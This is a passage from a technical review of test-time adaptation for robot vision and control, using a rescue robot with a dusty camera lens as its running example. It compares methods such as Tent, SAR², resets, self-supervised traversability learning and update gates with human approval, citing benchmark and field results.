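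They also tracked two quantities inside the network. The first, redundancy, measures how strongly the network's internal features rise and fall together. The second, inequity, measures bias towards particular classes. To calculate it, the program averages the features of many images, passes the average through the final classification layer and takes

I = ln C + Σ p′·ln p′

C is the number of classes and p′ is the resulting probability of each. I is 0 if the average image favours no class, and 6.9 if it is assigned to one of 1,000 classes with certainty. During the collapse, the growth of inequity accelerated from early on, while redundancy stayed level at first and then jumped.

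SAR², the 2025 extension of SAR, adds both quantities to the objective as penalties. It calculates them from a stored average feature for each class, so it can do this even when a batch contains only one image. Niu and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-C with the images sorted by class and without resetting the model between types of damage. SAR² reached 49.3% accuracy, compared with 27.4% for SAR and 30.6% for the frozen network. The accuracy of two other recent methods, DeYO and ReCAP, fell close to zero on blurred and bad-weather images.

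SAR² would need changes before it could run on the rescue robot. In these tests it did not begin updating until it had stored features for 100 classes, and a person detector may have only one or two. It also builds each stored feature from the model's own predictions, so if the detector has missed everyone since the dust arrived, there is no "person" feature to store.

### When clean images return

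Suppose the lens is wiped clean, but the detector's normalisation layers still hold the statistics from dusty images in the earlier example, a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 1. A clean background value of 10 would then produce an output of 2.5, higher than the 2 that a person normally produces, so the detector might report people everywhere. Recomputing the statistics on the next clean batch fixes this, but it does not undo any training of the weights.

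Kim and colleagues measured this forgetting for *AcTTA* by testing each network on clean CIFAR-100 images after every kind of damage:

| Method | Clean error after the first kind | Clean error after the fifteenth |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed statistics | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Tent | 26.7% | 48.4% |
| CoTTA | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| Tent with adjustable activations | 28.4% | 28.3% |

After the full sequence, Tent did worse on clean images than the frozen network's average on damaged ones. CoTTA barely changed over time, but from the start it made more errors on clean images than the simpler methods did. Adjustable activations avoided both problems.

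A single mission would involve fewer updates. A robot that processes ten frames a second would process 12,000 in 20 minutes, about as many as the 10,000 images CIFAR-100-C has for each kind of damage. Tent had forgotten little after its first 10,000 images. The comparison is rough because a robot's frames, unlike those images, are not all different. A robot that kept updating through several dusty rooms would be closer to the later results.

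Buffer layers make it easier for a model to return to clean images. Kim and colleagues found that, over a long sequence of changing images, Tent with buffer layers kept its accuracy on clean images much better than ordinary Tent. The original weights never change, so engineers can also remove the added layers once the lens is clean.

### Small batches, similar frames and mixed damage

Most published scores come from large batches of unrelated images. Maharana and colleagues give 64 images as the usual minimum for methods that depend on batch statistics. At ten frames a second, the robot would collect 64 frames in 6.4 seconds, but they might all show the same wall.

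Niu and colleagues changed the usual ImageNet-C test in three ways. They supplied images one at a time, sorted them by class, or shuffled all 15 kinds of damage together. They tested SAR and SAR² only on networks without batch normalisation. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Order of images | Normalisation | Frozen | Tent | SAR | SAR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | Batch | 18.0 | 0.1 | – | – |
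| One at a time | Group | 30.6 | 21.5 | 34.5 | 53.8 |
| One at a time | Layer | 29.9 | 47.7 | 56.3 | 67.4 |
| Sorted by class | Batch | 18.0 | 2.1 | – | – |
| Sorted by class | Group | 30.6 | 22.0 | 37.2 | 51.7 |
| Sorted by class | Layer | 29.9 | 47.3 | 58.0 | 64.6 |
| Mixed damage | Group | 30.6 | 13.4 | 38.3 | 43.3 |
| Mixed damage | Layer | 29.9 | 16.5 | 57.1 | 61.2 |

Random guessing achieves 0.1% accuracy with 1,000 classes. Engineers who expect to update a model in the field are therefore better off choosing a network without batch normalisation from the start. With layer normalisation, SAR² more than doubled the frozen network's accuracy in all three arrangements, which is the most encouraging benchmark result for a robot.

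The sorted images only approximate video. A thousand photographs of dogs show different dogs in different places, whereas a slow robot's successive frames are nearly identical, so updating a model from the robot's video is probably harder.

Buffer layers help Tent with small batches, but often not enough to make it better than leaving the network frozen. With two images per batch on CIFAR-10-C, Kim and colleagues used them to reduce Tent's error from 82.6% to 37.1%, below the frozen network's 43.5%. Recomputing the statistics without any training gave an even lower error of 32.9%. The buffer reduced Tent's error from 98.1% to 89.9% on CIFAR-100-C and from 96.3% to 93.1% on ImageNet-C, but the frozen networks did better, with errors of 46.8% and 82.0%.

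RoTTA, a 2023 method, handled batches of two images far better. It stores a small selection of recent images, balanced across the predicted classes, and trains on those. Its error on CIFAR-10-C was 21.6% with batches of either two or 16. On a robot, the store could hold views from several rooms instead of just those from the last few seconds.

The robot's images can also mix conditions within a single frame. In the earlier example, suppose the thin film covers only two thirds of the image, and an opaque patch over the rest produces a constant value of 5. The values across the whole image then have a mean of 6.7 and a standard deviation of 1.4. With these statistics, the output for a person behind the film is still about 2, but the output for ordinary background is 0.6 instead of 0, so the person stands out less. A map of the dirt would let the update program leave the opaque patch out of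 the calculation. The benchmarks do not test such mixed conditions, because their 15 standard kinds of damage affect the whole image.

### Learning rates chosen without labels

The learning rate can determine whether an update helps or ruins the model. Kim and colleagues tested Tent at four learning rates and four batch sizes on CIFAR-100-C, where the frozen network's error is 46.8%.

| Learning rate | 4 images | 16 images | 64 images | 128 images |
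|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.5 | 94.4 | 73.3 | 51.6 |
| 0.005 | 97.6 | 81.5 | 43.5 | 38.5 |
| 0.001 | 87.8 | 40.1 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| 0.0001 | 57.4 | 41.5 | 38.9 | 38.6 |

Of the learning rates in the table, 0.001 works best with batches of 128 images, but with batches of four it produces nearly twice the error of the frozen network. No rate in the table beats the frozen network at that batch size. A robot could not detect this by monitoring the entropy of its predictions, because Tent lowers entropy whether the predictions are right or wrong.

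Adjustable activations make the error less sensitive to the learning rate. With batches of four, the error stayed between 55.3% and 55.9% over a tenfold range of learning rates, which is still worse than the frozen network. On ImageNet-C, with the same batch size and a layer-normalised network, adjustable activations reduced Tent's error from 89.9% to 62.1%, but this only matched the frozen network.

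That last result seems to conflict with the finding by Niu and colleagues that Tent improved the accuracy of a layer-normalised network even with one image at a time. The two groups started from networks of different accuracy and may also have used different learning rates. Different rates could explain much of the disagreement, since a tenfold change in the rate changed Tent's error by 30 points in the table above.

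Kim and colleagues gave every method the learning rate that had scored best on labelled results. This makes the comparison fair, but it shows how each method performs after tuning. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, were stricter with their own method, choosing its settings on 5% of one held-out portion of a difficult benchmark and keeping them for all the other portions. The rescue robot's engineers could choose settings on synthetic dust in the same way, provided that those settings also suit real dust.

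### Resetting the model

A much simpler remedy is to discard the updates regularly. RDumb, which Press and colleagues proposed in 2023, restores all the source weights after a fixed number of updates, such as 1,000. They tested it on a benchmark they had built, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), in which one kind of damage slowly fades into another over a very long stream of images. RDumb performed about as well as, or better than, far more complex methods.

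Lim and colleagues repeated the comparison with current methods. ETA, the first base method in their table, is a version of Tent that trains only on selected low-entropy images. The figures are accuracies in percent for a batch-normalised network.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| CoTTA | 17.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| SAR | 37.9 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
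| ETA with periodic resets | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ETA with selective resets | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID with periodic resets | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID with selective resets | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

ETA collapsed on the hard stream, but with periodic resets it beat CoTTA and SAR at every level. RoTTA had worked well with pairs of images but scored only 2.3% even on the easy stream, so success with small batches evidently does not guarantee stability over a long run.

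Resets on a fixed schedule can come at the wrong time. If the rescue robot started updating at minute 20 and made one update a second, a reset after 1,000 updates would come just before minute 37. The robot would lose everything it had learned about the dust roughly three minutes before the firefighter wiped the lens, and would then carry the updates made after the reset into clean conditions.

Lim and colleagues' selective method resets only when the model's answers become unusually concentrated on a few classes. For each batch, the program averages the logits, converts the average into probabilities p and calculates

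K = Σ p·ln p

With two classes, K is −0.69 when the average prediction gives each a probability of 50%, and about −0.20 when it gives one a probability of 95%. If K rises above its running average, the program restores the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. It restores more layers when the rise is larger. Another term in the objective pulls weights that mattered earlier back towards their accumulated values, so a reset loses less of what the model has learned.

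On the hard stream, this raised ROID's accuracy to 22.2%, from 15.4% with periodic resets. The paper's headline improvement of 44% is relative, and the absolute gain is 6.8 percentage points. When Lim and colleagues varied the length of each kind of damage unpredictably, periodic resets reduced ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while selective resets raised it to 21.6%.

Answers can become concentrated without a collapse. If the robot leaves a room full of people for an empty one, a working detector will suddenly give the same answer for every frame. Lim and colleagues argue that an unnecessary reset does little harm, and in one experiment, on images spread evenly over the classes, accuracy rose when they made false resets more frequent. In a building where almost every frame is empty, however, the running average would settle near its maximum, and a real collapse to "nobody" would hardly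 raise K.

Resets may also discard something the model will need again. *SloMo-Fast* (Iftee, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection and proposes a student with two teachers. One teacher follows the student quickly, while the other changes slowly and learns from stored average features for each class, which preserve what the model learned under earlier conditions. The final answer combines the outputs of the student and the slow teacher. When groups of damage recurred in cycles on ImageNet-C, the error was 51.9%, compared with 56.4% for selective resets.

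Lim and colleagues found the opposite. They repeated four difficult kinds of damage 20 times, and ROID with selective resets improved from 35.7% accuracy on the first visit to 43.0% on the last. With periodic resets, its accuracy went from 35.6% to 35.8%. The two groups used different cycles and each found its own method best, so it is unclear from these results which method is better when conditions recur. Across 11 arrangements of images, Iftee and colleagues' method had an average error of 34.7%, only 1.6 points lower than ROID's.

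When someone wipes a dusty lens, the robot could save the adapted weights and reload them if similar dust returns. This may take less computation than adapting the model again. Methods like Tent change so few weights that storing several versions would take almost no memory.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Maharana and colleagues warn against treating these scores as a measure of a model's general ability to adapt. The standard tests apply the same types of image damage in the same order and at the same severity, and every image belongs to a class the model was trained to recognise. In a building, however, a single frame can contain dust, darkness and an unfamiliar object.

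Gains on real photographs also look smaller. A survey by Maharana and colleagues lists results for the real driving images in ACDC, where a frozen transformer scored 56.7% mIoU, CoTTA reached 59.3% and the best listed method, Hybrid-TTA (2025), reached 62.2%. Tent lowered the score to 54.2%, because the network normalises each image separately and gains nothing from new batch statistics. Hybrid-TTA's gain of 5.5 points is useful, but in the same survey simple updates more than halved the error on the artificially corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C.

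Nearly all the experiments involve classification rather than detection. Most regions a detector examines are background, so an update that makes it more confident about every region may make it more confident that each one contains no object.

Few benchmarks retest the model on clean images to check for forgetting. Most also let the model finish each update before the next batch arrives, but a moving robot keeps receiving images during an update. On the hardware that Iftee and colleagues used, Tent took 0.01 seconds per batch, SloMo-Fast 0.24 and CoTTA 1.85. That setting was much less constrained than a battery-powered computer that also has to run the robot's other networks.

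In a benchmark, the model's output doesn't affect which image comes next. But a robot's detections help determine where it goes, so an update that makes it miss a person can also make it leave the room. It then never records the closer views that might have corrected the mistake, and its later updates use images of other places.

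## Experiments with robots that update themselves

A moving robot can gather evidence that a benchmark's stored images cannot provide. For example, if its vision model rates a patch of ground as firm, the robot can drive onto it to check. Researchers have used such evidence to update robots since at least 2010, mostly to improve how the robots move rather than how they recognise people. They ran some experiments entirely in simulation, some in a laboratory with controlled disturbances, and some in the field on natural ground.

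### Learning which ground is passable

*FLINT* (2026) points out that whether a robot can cross a piece of ground depends on the robot as well as the ground. Labels made for one robot may be wrong for another, so many field robots learn from their own driving or walking.

One of the longest field trials appears in a Carnegie Mellon thesis by Sofman (2010), *Online Learning Techniques for Improving Robot Navigation in Unfamiliar Domains*. Two large off-road vehicles, Spinner and Crusher, could judge nearby ground well with their laser scanners, but at a distance the readings were too sparse to interpret. Sofman's program used the nearby judgements to label the distant views:

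1. The vehicle records the colour and the few laser readings of a distant patch.
2. Once the patch is within 12 metres, the short-range system estimates how costly it is to cross.
3. The program pairs that cost with the earlier view and updates a linear model that predicts cost from appearance.
4. If the short-range estimate improves as the vehicle gets closer, the program removes the old example from the model and adds the better one.

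The last step removes an example's contribution exactly, because the model multiplies the contributions of separate examples and can divide one out again. A neural network has no equally simple way to undo the effect of one wrong label.

Learning cut the vehicle's time on the test courses by 34%, from 1,370 seconds to 898, and the distance it drove by 13%. Each course began with an untrained model, whose predictions improved little after about three minutes. The comparison covers less than two kilometres of driving with each method, but the program later ran for over 740 km in official tests for DARPA. The benefit depended on the terrain. At Fort Bliss in Texas, where obstacles were small and scattered, the vehicle drove faster with learning, but its route was barely shorter.

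Newer systems take their labels from what the robot feels. Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments*, recorded about 50,000 images on 11 kinds of outdoor ground with a four-legged Spot and a wheeled Husky. A small network compresses the readings from the motors, joints and motion sensors into 16 numbers. Five minutes on smooth ground provide a reference average a, and the score for any other stretch, with numbers p, is

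T = (a · p)/(‖a‖‖p‖)

A score near 1 means the ground feels like the reference. The program then locates the robot's path in its camera images and trains a small visual network to predict the score from the ground's appearance.

*Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (Murillo-González and Liu, 2025) describes a wheeled robot that infers hidden conditions, such as mud or loose mulch, by comparing its commands with its actual motion, without using a camera. It stores a description of each condition during training and later selects the closest match. Of the systems compared in field tests, only this one completed a steep, bumpy course.

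A robot that learns only from ground it has crossed has no examples of failure. In *I Move Therefore I Learn* (de Miguel, Beltrán and colleagues, 2025), a person first drives the robot around, and the robot then compares new ground with what it crossed. *Self-Supervised Traversability Learning with Online Prototype Adaptation for Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a risk in a related method, in which a network learns to reconstruct images of crossed ground and the robot treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of danger. The network may also reconstruct impassable ground accurately, and the robot would then rate it as easy to cross.

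In *Online Adaptive Traversability Estimation through Interaction for Unstructured, Densely Vegetated Environments*, Ruetz, Lawrance and colleagues (2025) included collisions in the training data. When the model performs poorly in new vegetation, an operator steers the robot by remote control and records what stops it. In field tests, eight minutes of data were enough to reach a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.63, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The training ran on the robot's own 25-watt processor. The system uses only LiDAR, partly because Ruetz and colleagues consider camera methods prone to catastrophic failure when something blocks the view or the light is poor. Using LiDAR avoids the problem of a dirty lens, but the system does not repair a vision model.

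### Why driving gives better labels than guessing

Dust that misleads a model also corrupts its pseudo-labels. Suppose a dusty camera makes a model rate 30 of 100 soft patches as firm. Pseudo-labels are the model's own predictions, so they repeat all 30 mistakes. If the robot instead drives onto the patches and labels them with a slip sensor that misjudges 5% of them, about five labels will be wrong, and the dust will not have caused those errors.

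The robot must still attach each label to the right part of the image. If its heading estimate is off by 3 degrees, a label for ground 5 metres ahead lands about 26 cm to one side, which may be enough to mark rubble as part of a firm path. *FLINT* also distinguishes between labels for a safe foothold, a stretch driven without a collision, and ground that merely looks like ground already crossed. The distinction matters because a robot can drive over broken glass without a collision and still damage a tyre.

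In the collapsed building, driving could help the robot judge ground seen through the thin film of dust, but not whether the dim shape is a person. The robot should steer around the shape whether it is a person or rubble, so its wheel data would be the same either way.

### Legged robots carrying extra weight

*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues, October 2026) adapts walking controllers without any measured outcome to learn from. Engineers often train such controllers by trial and error in simulation, using an actor network that selects each movement and a critic network that predicts how much reward will follow. They usually discard the critic after training, but Alfarra and colleagues keep it on the robot, frozen, and use it to evaluate the actor's movements.

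Their simpler method, QMAX, stores the latest 16,000 sensor readings. After every 128 control steps, it samples about 2,000 of them and adjusts the actor slightly to raise the average of

Q(o, π(o))

where o is a stored reading, π(o) is the movement that the actor chooses for it, and Q is the critic's prediction. The critic was trained in normal conditions and can be overconfident in new ones. The second method, TEMPO, therefore maximises Q + 0.5·H, where H is the entropy of the critic's prediction. It favours movements about which the critic is less certain, whereas Tent trains a model to be more certain. TEMPO also keeps the readings with the lowest predicted reward instead of the latest ones, so it practises on the hardest moments.

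Alfarra and colleagues tested QMAX and TEMPO in simulation on two four-legged robots and a humanoid, with slippery floors, rocky ground and added weight. In the tests that combined two changes, the largest gain came when a four-legged Go2 carried 5 kg on its body over rocky ground. Its reward fell from 25.6 in normal conditions to 7.8 without adaptation. QMAX raised the reward to 9.9, and TEMPO raised it to 14.6, recovering about 38% of the loss.

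In a laboratory test, a real Go2 with weights bolted to two legs ran TEMPO on its own computer, adapting for four minutes. Its average score for following speed commands rose from 89.8 to 98.7 out of 150. Scores improved for all five commands, by between 2 and 15 points, but each test consisted of only five three-second trials. There is no score for the robot without weights, so we don't know how much of the lost performance TEMPO recovered on real hardware.

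The critic's prediction is more like a pseudo-label than a measurement. Freezing the critic stops its errors from growing with each update, but the actor can still learn to exploit them. Alfarra and colleagues warn that adaptation may suffer if the critic is badly wrong. The networks in these tests received joint angles and motion readings, not images. If a critic relied on the same dusty camera as the actor, the dust could cause errors in both.

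### Ensembles that repair themselves

Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, take the training signal from a group of networks. Each network sees a different random selection of the robot's sensor readings, so one faulty sensor misleads only some of them. Each proposes a movement and a variance, which expresses its uncertainty. The program combines the proposals, giving more influence to the confident networks, and then trains every network towards the combined movement. In that training, network n has the weight

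w = 1 − k², where k = v/(v + vₙ)

Here v is the variance of the combined proposal and vₙ is the variance of the network's own proposal. If v is 1, an uncertain network with vₙ = 9 has k = 0.1 and a weight of 0.99, while a confident network with vₙ = 1 has k = 0.5 and a weight of 0.75. The program updates the weights after every control step.

All the repair experiments were simulations. In the first, Lemmel and colleagues added a constant error to one joint-angle reading of a four-legged robot, which could then no longer walk. Over 100 episodes, the ensembles whose networks each received about 50% or 70% of the readings recovered nearly all their original performance. An ensemble whose networks received every reading did not recover, and neither did any ensemble with learning switched off. Performance recovered partially when a sensor failed completely and reported only zero. In a third test,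 with steadily growing noise, a two-legged running robot that kept learning travelled further before it collapsed.

The method depends on a network's uncertainty estimate rising when its predictions become unreliable, which often doesn't happen in vision models. It also needs some networks whose inputs the fault doesn't affect. On the rescue robot, an ensemble might include networks that use only the thermal camera, but dividing one camera's pixels among the networks would help little if dust covered the whole lens. Lemmel and colleagues have yet to test faults in several sensors at once, or faults that depend on the robot's movements, such as dust thrown up by its tracks.

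### Relearning after a surprise

The robots in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) retrain themselves when their predictions fail. A network called a world model predicts the next 15 sensor readings and rewards. If the average error moves more than three standard deviations from its usual level, the program starts retraining the world model and the controller. It stops when the errors and several training measures have settled.

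In simulation, a four-legged ANYmal robot with one weakened leg regained a steady walk after about four minutes on average, although in one further run the measures never settled and the program stopped. In the laboratory, Domberg and Schildbach moved a controller from simulation to a real one-tenth-scale car. At first, the car drove jerkily and crashed into the track's walls. It needed about eight minutes to drive steadily and roughly 33 to match its reward in simulation. They then put socks on its rear wheels to reduce grip. The reward fell by about 20%, and the car learned to drive more slowly.

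The socks barely changed the average prediction error, because only the prediction of how fast the car turned became much worse. The problem showed up in the falling reward instead. A search robot has no such signal, because it cannot tell from its sensor readings that it has just missed a person. Domberg and Schildbach also acknowledge that a robot learning this way must make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it. Repeated mistakes are tolerable for a model car on a closed track, but not for a 50 kg robot beside a casualty.

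### Surroundings that mislead a robot about its position

*Don't Fool Me Twice* (Ravie, Jong and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest of these experiments to a camera problem. Many robots track their position by following visual details from frame to frame, and a blank wall has few details to follow. In a laboratory test, Ravie and colleagues hung plain bedsheets near the turns of a corridor 2.5 metres wide and drove a wheeled robot through it. They also used pocket torches to dazzle its depth camera.

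The robot learns from the uncertainty in its position estimate, which its tracking software already calculates. A drive through undisturbed surroundings sets the normal level. When the uncertainty rises too far above that level, the program sends an image and a description of the event to a vision-language model, which identifies the likely cause. The program stores that object's visual features in a "danger library" and uses a bell-shaped curve to estimate how the disturbance fades with distance. With a spread of one metre, the effect of a small object is 61% of its peak at one metre and 14% at two. The route planner then keeps the robot away from similar objects.

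Over 40 successful runs past the sheets, the average time with a degraded position estimate fell from 8.33 to 3.70 seconds. The times varied widely, with standard deviations of 7.62 and 6.66 seconds. In a separate simulation, fans, vents and open windows pushed a drone off course in a warehouse. The drone survived 81.8% of flights with the full method and 40.9% with a planner that only avoided obstacles. With a version that learned the same causes but kept a fixed 2.5 metres away from them, it survived 72.7%, or about two fewer flights than with the full method.

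The robot learned where its vision networks would fail and drove elsewhere. It did not update the networks, which avoids the risk of model collapse. But the method only works if the cause of a failure is visible, and it relies on a single answer from the vision-language model to identify that cause. Dust on the lens is not an object in the room, so the model could wrongly attribute the failure to a nearby wall. The robot might then keep avoiding similar walls after someone had wiped the lens.

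### What retraining costs on board

A robot has to share its computer between learning and acting. *Remembrall* (Ramanujam, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this on a Jetson Nano, a small board common on drones, using recorded drone and dashcam video. Ekya, an older system that repeatedly retrains one model, used 84% of the graphics processor's time for retraining. Its median accuracy was 60% lower than on a server processor, mainly because so little time remained for analysing the video. The board cannot divide its graphics processor between retraining and analysis, so only one can run at a time.

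Remembrall makes retraining less demanding by keeping two copies of the model. A base model changes slowly and holds what different scenes have in common, while a specialised copy handles the current scene. Every 30 seconds, the system selects a few varied images about which the base model is uncertain. A larger "teacher" network labels them, and the system trains a new specialised copy from the base. Training stops early if accuracy levels off or the scene changes. Most sessions take 2 to 6 seconds, and the second copy and other data add less than 1 GB of memory use. Retraining uses between about a tenth and a third of the resources that the older systems need. Choosing the images carefully matters most, since median accuracy fell from 69.3% to 39.7% without that step.

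At top speed, Athena would drive 3 to 9 metres without a new detection during a pause of 2 to 6 seconds. Over the 20 dusty minutes, 40 sessions would take a total of 80 seconds to 4 minutes. Athena's computer is far more powerful than the Nano, but it also runs the robot's other networks. Alfarra and colleagues avoided pauses by running adaptation on one of four processor cores and the controller on two others. This was possible because their networks didn't process images and so were small enough.

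Energy is a smaller problem for a robot of this size. A 25-watt processor like the one Ruetz and colleagues used would consume about 8 watt-hours in 20 minutes, or 2% of Athena's 420 watt-hours. A palm-sized drone has much less energy to spare.

Ramanujam and colleagues scored Remembrall against the outputs of large teacher networks, so its reported accuracy measures agreement with those networks, not with human labels. If a teacher network missed a person obscured by dust, the smaller model would be trained to miss them too, and the score would not count this as an error.

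### When conditions return to normal

| Study | Setting | Time or data | Return to earlier conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofman | Field | About 3 minutes | Not tested; each course began untrained |
| Hindel and colleagues | Field recordings | 50,000 images | Replays 200 stored visual features to limit forgetting |
| Ruetz and colleagues | Field | 8 minutes | Trains only on data from the new site |
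| Alfarra and colleagues | Simulation | One update per 128 control steps | No loss of performance |
| Alfarra and colleagues | Laboratory | 4 minutes | Not tested |
| Lemmel and colleagues | Simulation | 100 episodes for a shifted sensor | Not tested |
| Domberg and Schildbach | Simulation and laboratory | 4 to 8 minutes to stabilise | Discards older data on purpose |
| Ravie and colleagues | Simulation and laboratory | A few encounters | Vision networks unchanged; learned dangers stay stored |
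| Ramanujam and colleagues | Recorded video | 2 to 6 seconds per session | Accuracy kept after a 30-second change of scene |

Alfarra and colleagues found in simulation that the updates caused no forgetting. They gradually increased the weight on a Go2's leg or body while QMAX or TEMPO adapted the controller, then removed the weight and stopped the updates. Both adapted controllers immediately performed as well as the original. By contrast, Tent's error on clean images nearly doubled in the long benchmark sequence. Alfarra and colleagues conclude that the updates mostly changed behaviour in the situations the weight created.

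The frozen critic may be another reason, because it still gives higher scores to movements that worked in normal conditions. In a separate test with 4 kg on the leg, a penalty for departing from the original behaviour lowered the reward from 16.8 to as little as 15.6, which suggests that keeping the controller near its original weights would also have reduced performance. These results come from a few networks that process body-sensor readings, and a vision model trained on dusty images may forget much more.

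Remembrall's method of protecting its base model suits brief changes. After each session, the base model moves part of the way towards the newly specialised copy, by 30% if the scene resembles the previous one and 5% if it doesn't. In tests with 30-second clips, this kept the base model useful when the original scene returned, whereas replacing it completely made it worse. With a dusty lens, however, only the first session would look unfamiliar. If every later session counted as a familiar scene and ended at the same weights, the base model would be about 97% of the way to them after five and a half minutes. The robot would need a separate saved copy of the clean model to return to after 20 minutes of dust.

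### When an update changes the route

If a robot wrongly rates ground as safe, the error tends to correct itself. For example, a robot that rates mud as firm drives in, gets stuck and collects a label that contradicts the rating. But if it wrongly rates ground as unsafe, the error can last indefinitely, because the robot never visits that ground. Ruetz and colleagues describe an earlier robot that learned to walk on a gravel path instead of the grass beside it. That is a sensible choice, but a robot that stays on gravel gathers no further evidence about grass.

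Sofman's vehicle corrected one such error. Its model for aerial images first rated the shadow of a tree as very difficult to cross, then lowered that estimate as the vehicle explored more of the area. This correction was possible because the vehicle's route included other ground with similar features.

For a person detector, missing a person is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. Suppose a building contains ten dim shapes, five of them people, and the robot moves closer to any shape that its detector flags. The source model flags eight shapes, including all five people, and the closer views provide eight labels. After a bad update, the detector flags only two shapes, both of them people. The robot checks these two and finds that both detections were correct, so its own checks support the update even though the detector now misses three people.

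The robot could guard against this by also checking a few shapes at random. If it checked two of the eight that the updated detector ignored, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one of the three missed people. The extra visits take time, which is scarce in a rescue. An operator could choose which shapes to check better than random selection would, much as Ruetz and colleagues' operator steers their robot into vegetation to find out what stops it.

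How often a robot updates its model affects how far such an error can spread. Remembrall changes its model every 30 seconds, which leaves time for a short test before the new version affects the route. Lemmel and colleagues' ensemble changes after every control step, so each change affects the next movement before anyone can test it.

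## Checking an updated model before and after it takes control

A few minutes after the dust arrives, the rescue robot might have an updated copy of its detector, trained on images taken through the dirty lens. Testing the copy on the stored clean held-out set can reveal forgetting, but not whether the copy now finds more people in dust, because a copy that had learned nothing would also pass.

### How many labels a dusty test needs

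To measure performance in dust, someone has to label dusty images. If a detector misses 5% of people, the chance that it finds the person in every one of n independent images is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. If the detector misses no one in 59 such images, we can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%. At ten seconds an image, labelling them takes just under ten minutes.

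Good detectors often fail this test. A detector with a true error rate of 2% makes at least one mistake in 59 images about 70% of the time. Engineers can allow one mistake and still support the same conclusion if they test 93 images, or two mistakes if they test 124.

Consecutive video frames don't count as independent images. At ten frames a second, 59 frames cover about six seconds and may all show one person against one wall. To collect 59 nearly independent images, the robot would have to meet dozens of people in different positions and surroundings, which is unlikely in a collapsed building.

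Showing that the copy is better than the source model takes fewer labels. The robot can run both on the same images and ask the operator to label only those where they disagree on whether a person is present. If the models were equally good, the copy would be right in about half of these cases. It would have a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of being right in all of five independent disagreements, and a 3.5% chance of being right in at least seven of eight. Engineers have to fix the number of disagreements beforehand, because stopping as soon as the copy is ahead would favour the copy. The comparison doesn't show that either model is good enough, and it leaves out anyone whom both models miss.

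### An update gate, step by step

An update gate is a procedure that keeps a new model from controlling the robot until it has passed certain tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends a long sequence of tests for learned controllers, including simulator stress tests and a limited release. A robot in the middle of a mission could use a shorter version:

1. **Train a copy.** The source model keeps running while the program updates a copy of its weights.
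2. **Test it on stored images.** The program rejects the copy if its recall on the clean held-out set has dropped, or its false alarms have risen, by more than a fixed margin.
3. **Test it on fresh images.** The labels can come from the operator, the thermal camera or a view through a cleaner part of the lens. Images used to train the copy don't count.
4. **Run it without control.** Both models process every frame, but the robot acts only on the source model's output. Engineers call this shadow mode.
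5. **Switch.** The copy takes control, and the source model keeps running in the background.
6. **Watch, and roll back if necessary.** If a monitor raises an alarm, the robot returns to the earlier version.

*Physical AI* adds that engineers should record how much data and human effort each update needed and whether the robot now recovers from failures more reliably.

Shadow mode can find faults that isolated tests miss. In experiments on upgrades to robot software, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that isolated tests found 60% of the regressions caught before activation, and shadow mode found the other 40%. One kind of fault, unstable retrying, appeared only under live timing. A vision update could also have a timing fault, for example if the copy runs too slowly when sharing the computer. But in shadow mode the copy receives only images taken along the source model's route.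 If the copy detects a person in a dim shape and the source model doesn't, the robot may drive past without taking the closer look needed to tell which model is right.

Gates also make mistakes. The one in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), which tests new robot skills on held-out episodes, rejected 22.5% of sound updates. A separate detector for faults after deployment missed three of twelve faults. When a gate rejects a sound update, the robot keeps its old model. In heavy synthetic dust, the detectors in AegisBench found at most 16% of people, so a very strict gate could leave the robot with a detector that hardly works.

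Time is the other difficulty. If the robot spends three minutes collecting images, one minute training and one minute on the stored test, and the operator then labels 59 images, the copy takes control at about minute 35, about five minutes before the firefighter wipes the lens. Labelling eight disagreements instead would take 80 seconds, and the copy would take control at about minute 26 if eight independent disagreements turn up that quickly.

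Software companies reduce the risk of switching versions with a canary release, which gives the new version to a small share of users first. A single robot can't divide users this way, but it could let the copy add detections without removing any of the source model's. If the source model finds 30 of 100 people in dust and the copy finds 50, with 25 in common, the two together find 55. The copy alone would miss five people whom the source model had found. Using both means the robot has to deal with false alarms from each and have enough computing power to run them.

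*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that conditions may keep changing while engineers compare the source model with the updated model, and that the change may already have corrupted the updated model. If the air clears just after the switch, the updated model will seem to have improved the results even if the source model would have done better. Running both models on the same frames avoids this error, which is a good reason to keep the source model running after the switch.

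### A prototype from the US Navy

The US Navy has built a prototype with many of these parts. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, describe a system that they hope to use for tracking activity on the decks of aircraft carriers. It contains several small image classifiers, each with two sets of weights. The active set changes as the system learns, and the reserved set stays fixed until the active one replaces it. Replacement requires three conditions:

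- A human supervisor approves, unless the engineers have switched this requirement off.
- The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
- The current weights fail those standards, or they perform worse than the new ones and the engineers have told the system to maximise performance.

The third condition lets the system keep its current weights if they meet the standards, which avoids the risk of a needless update.

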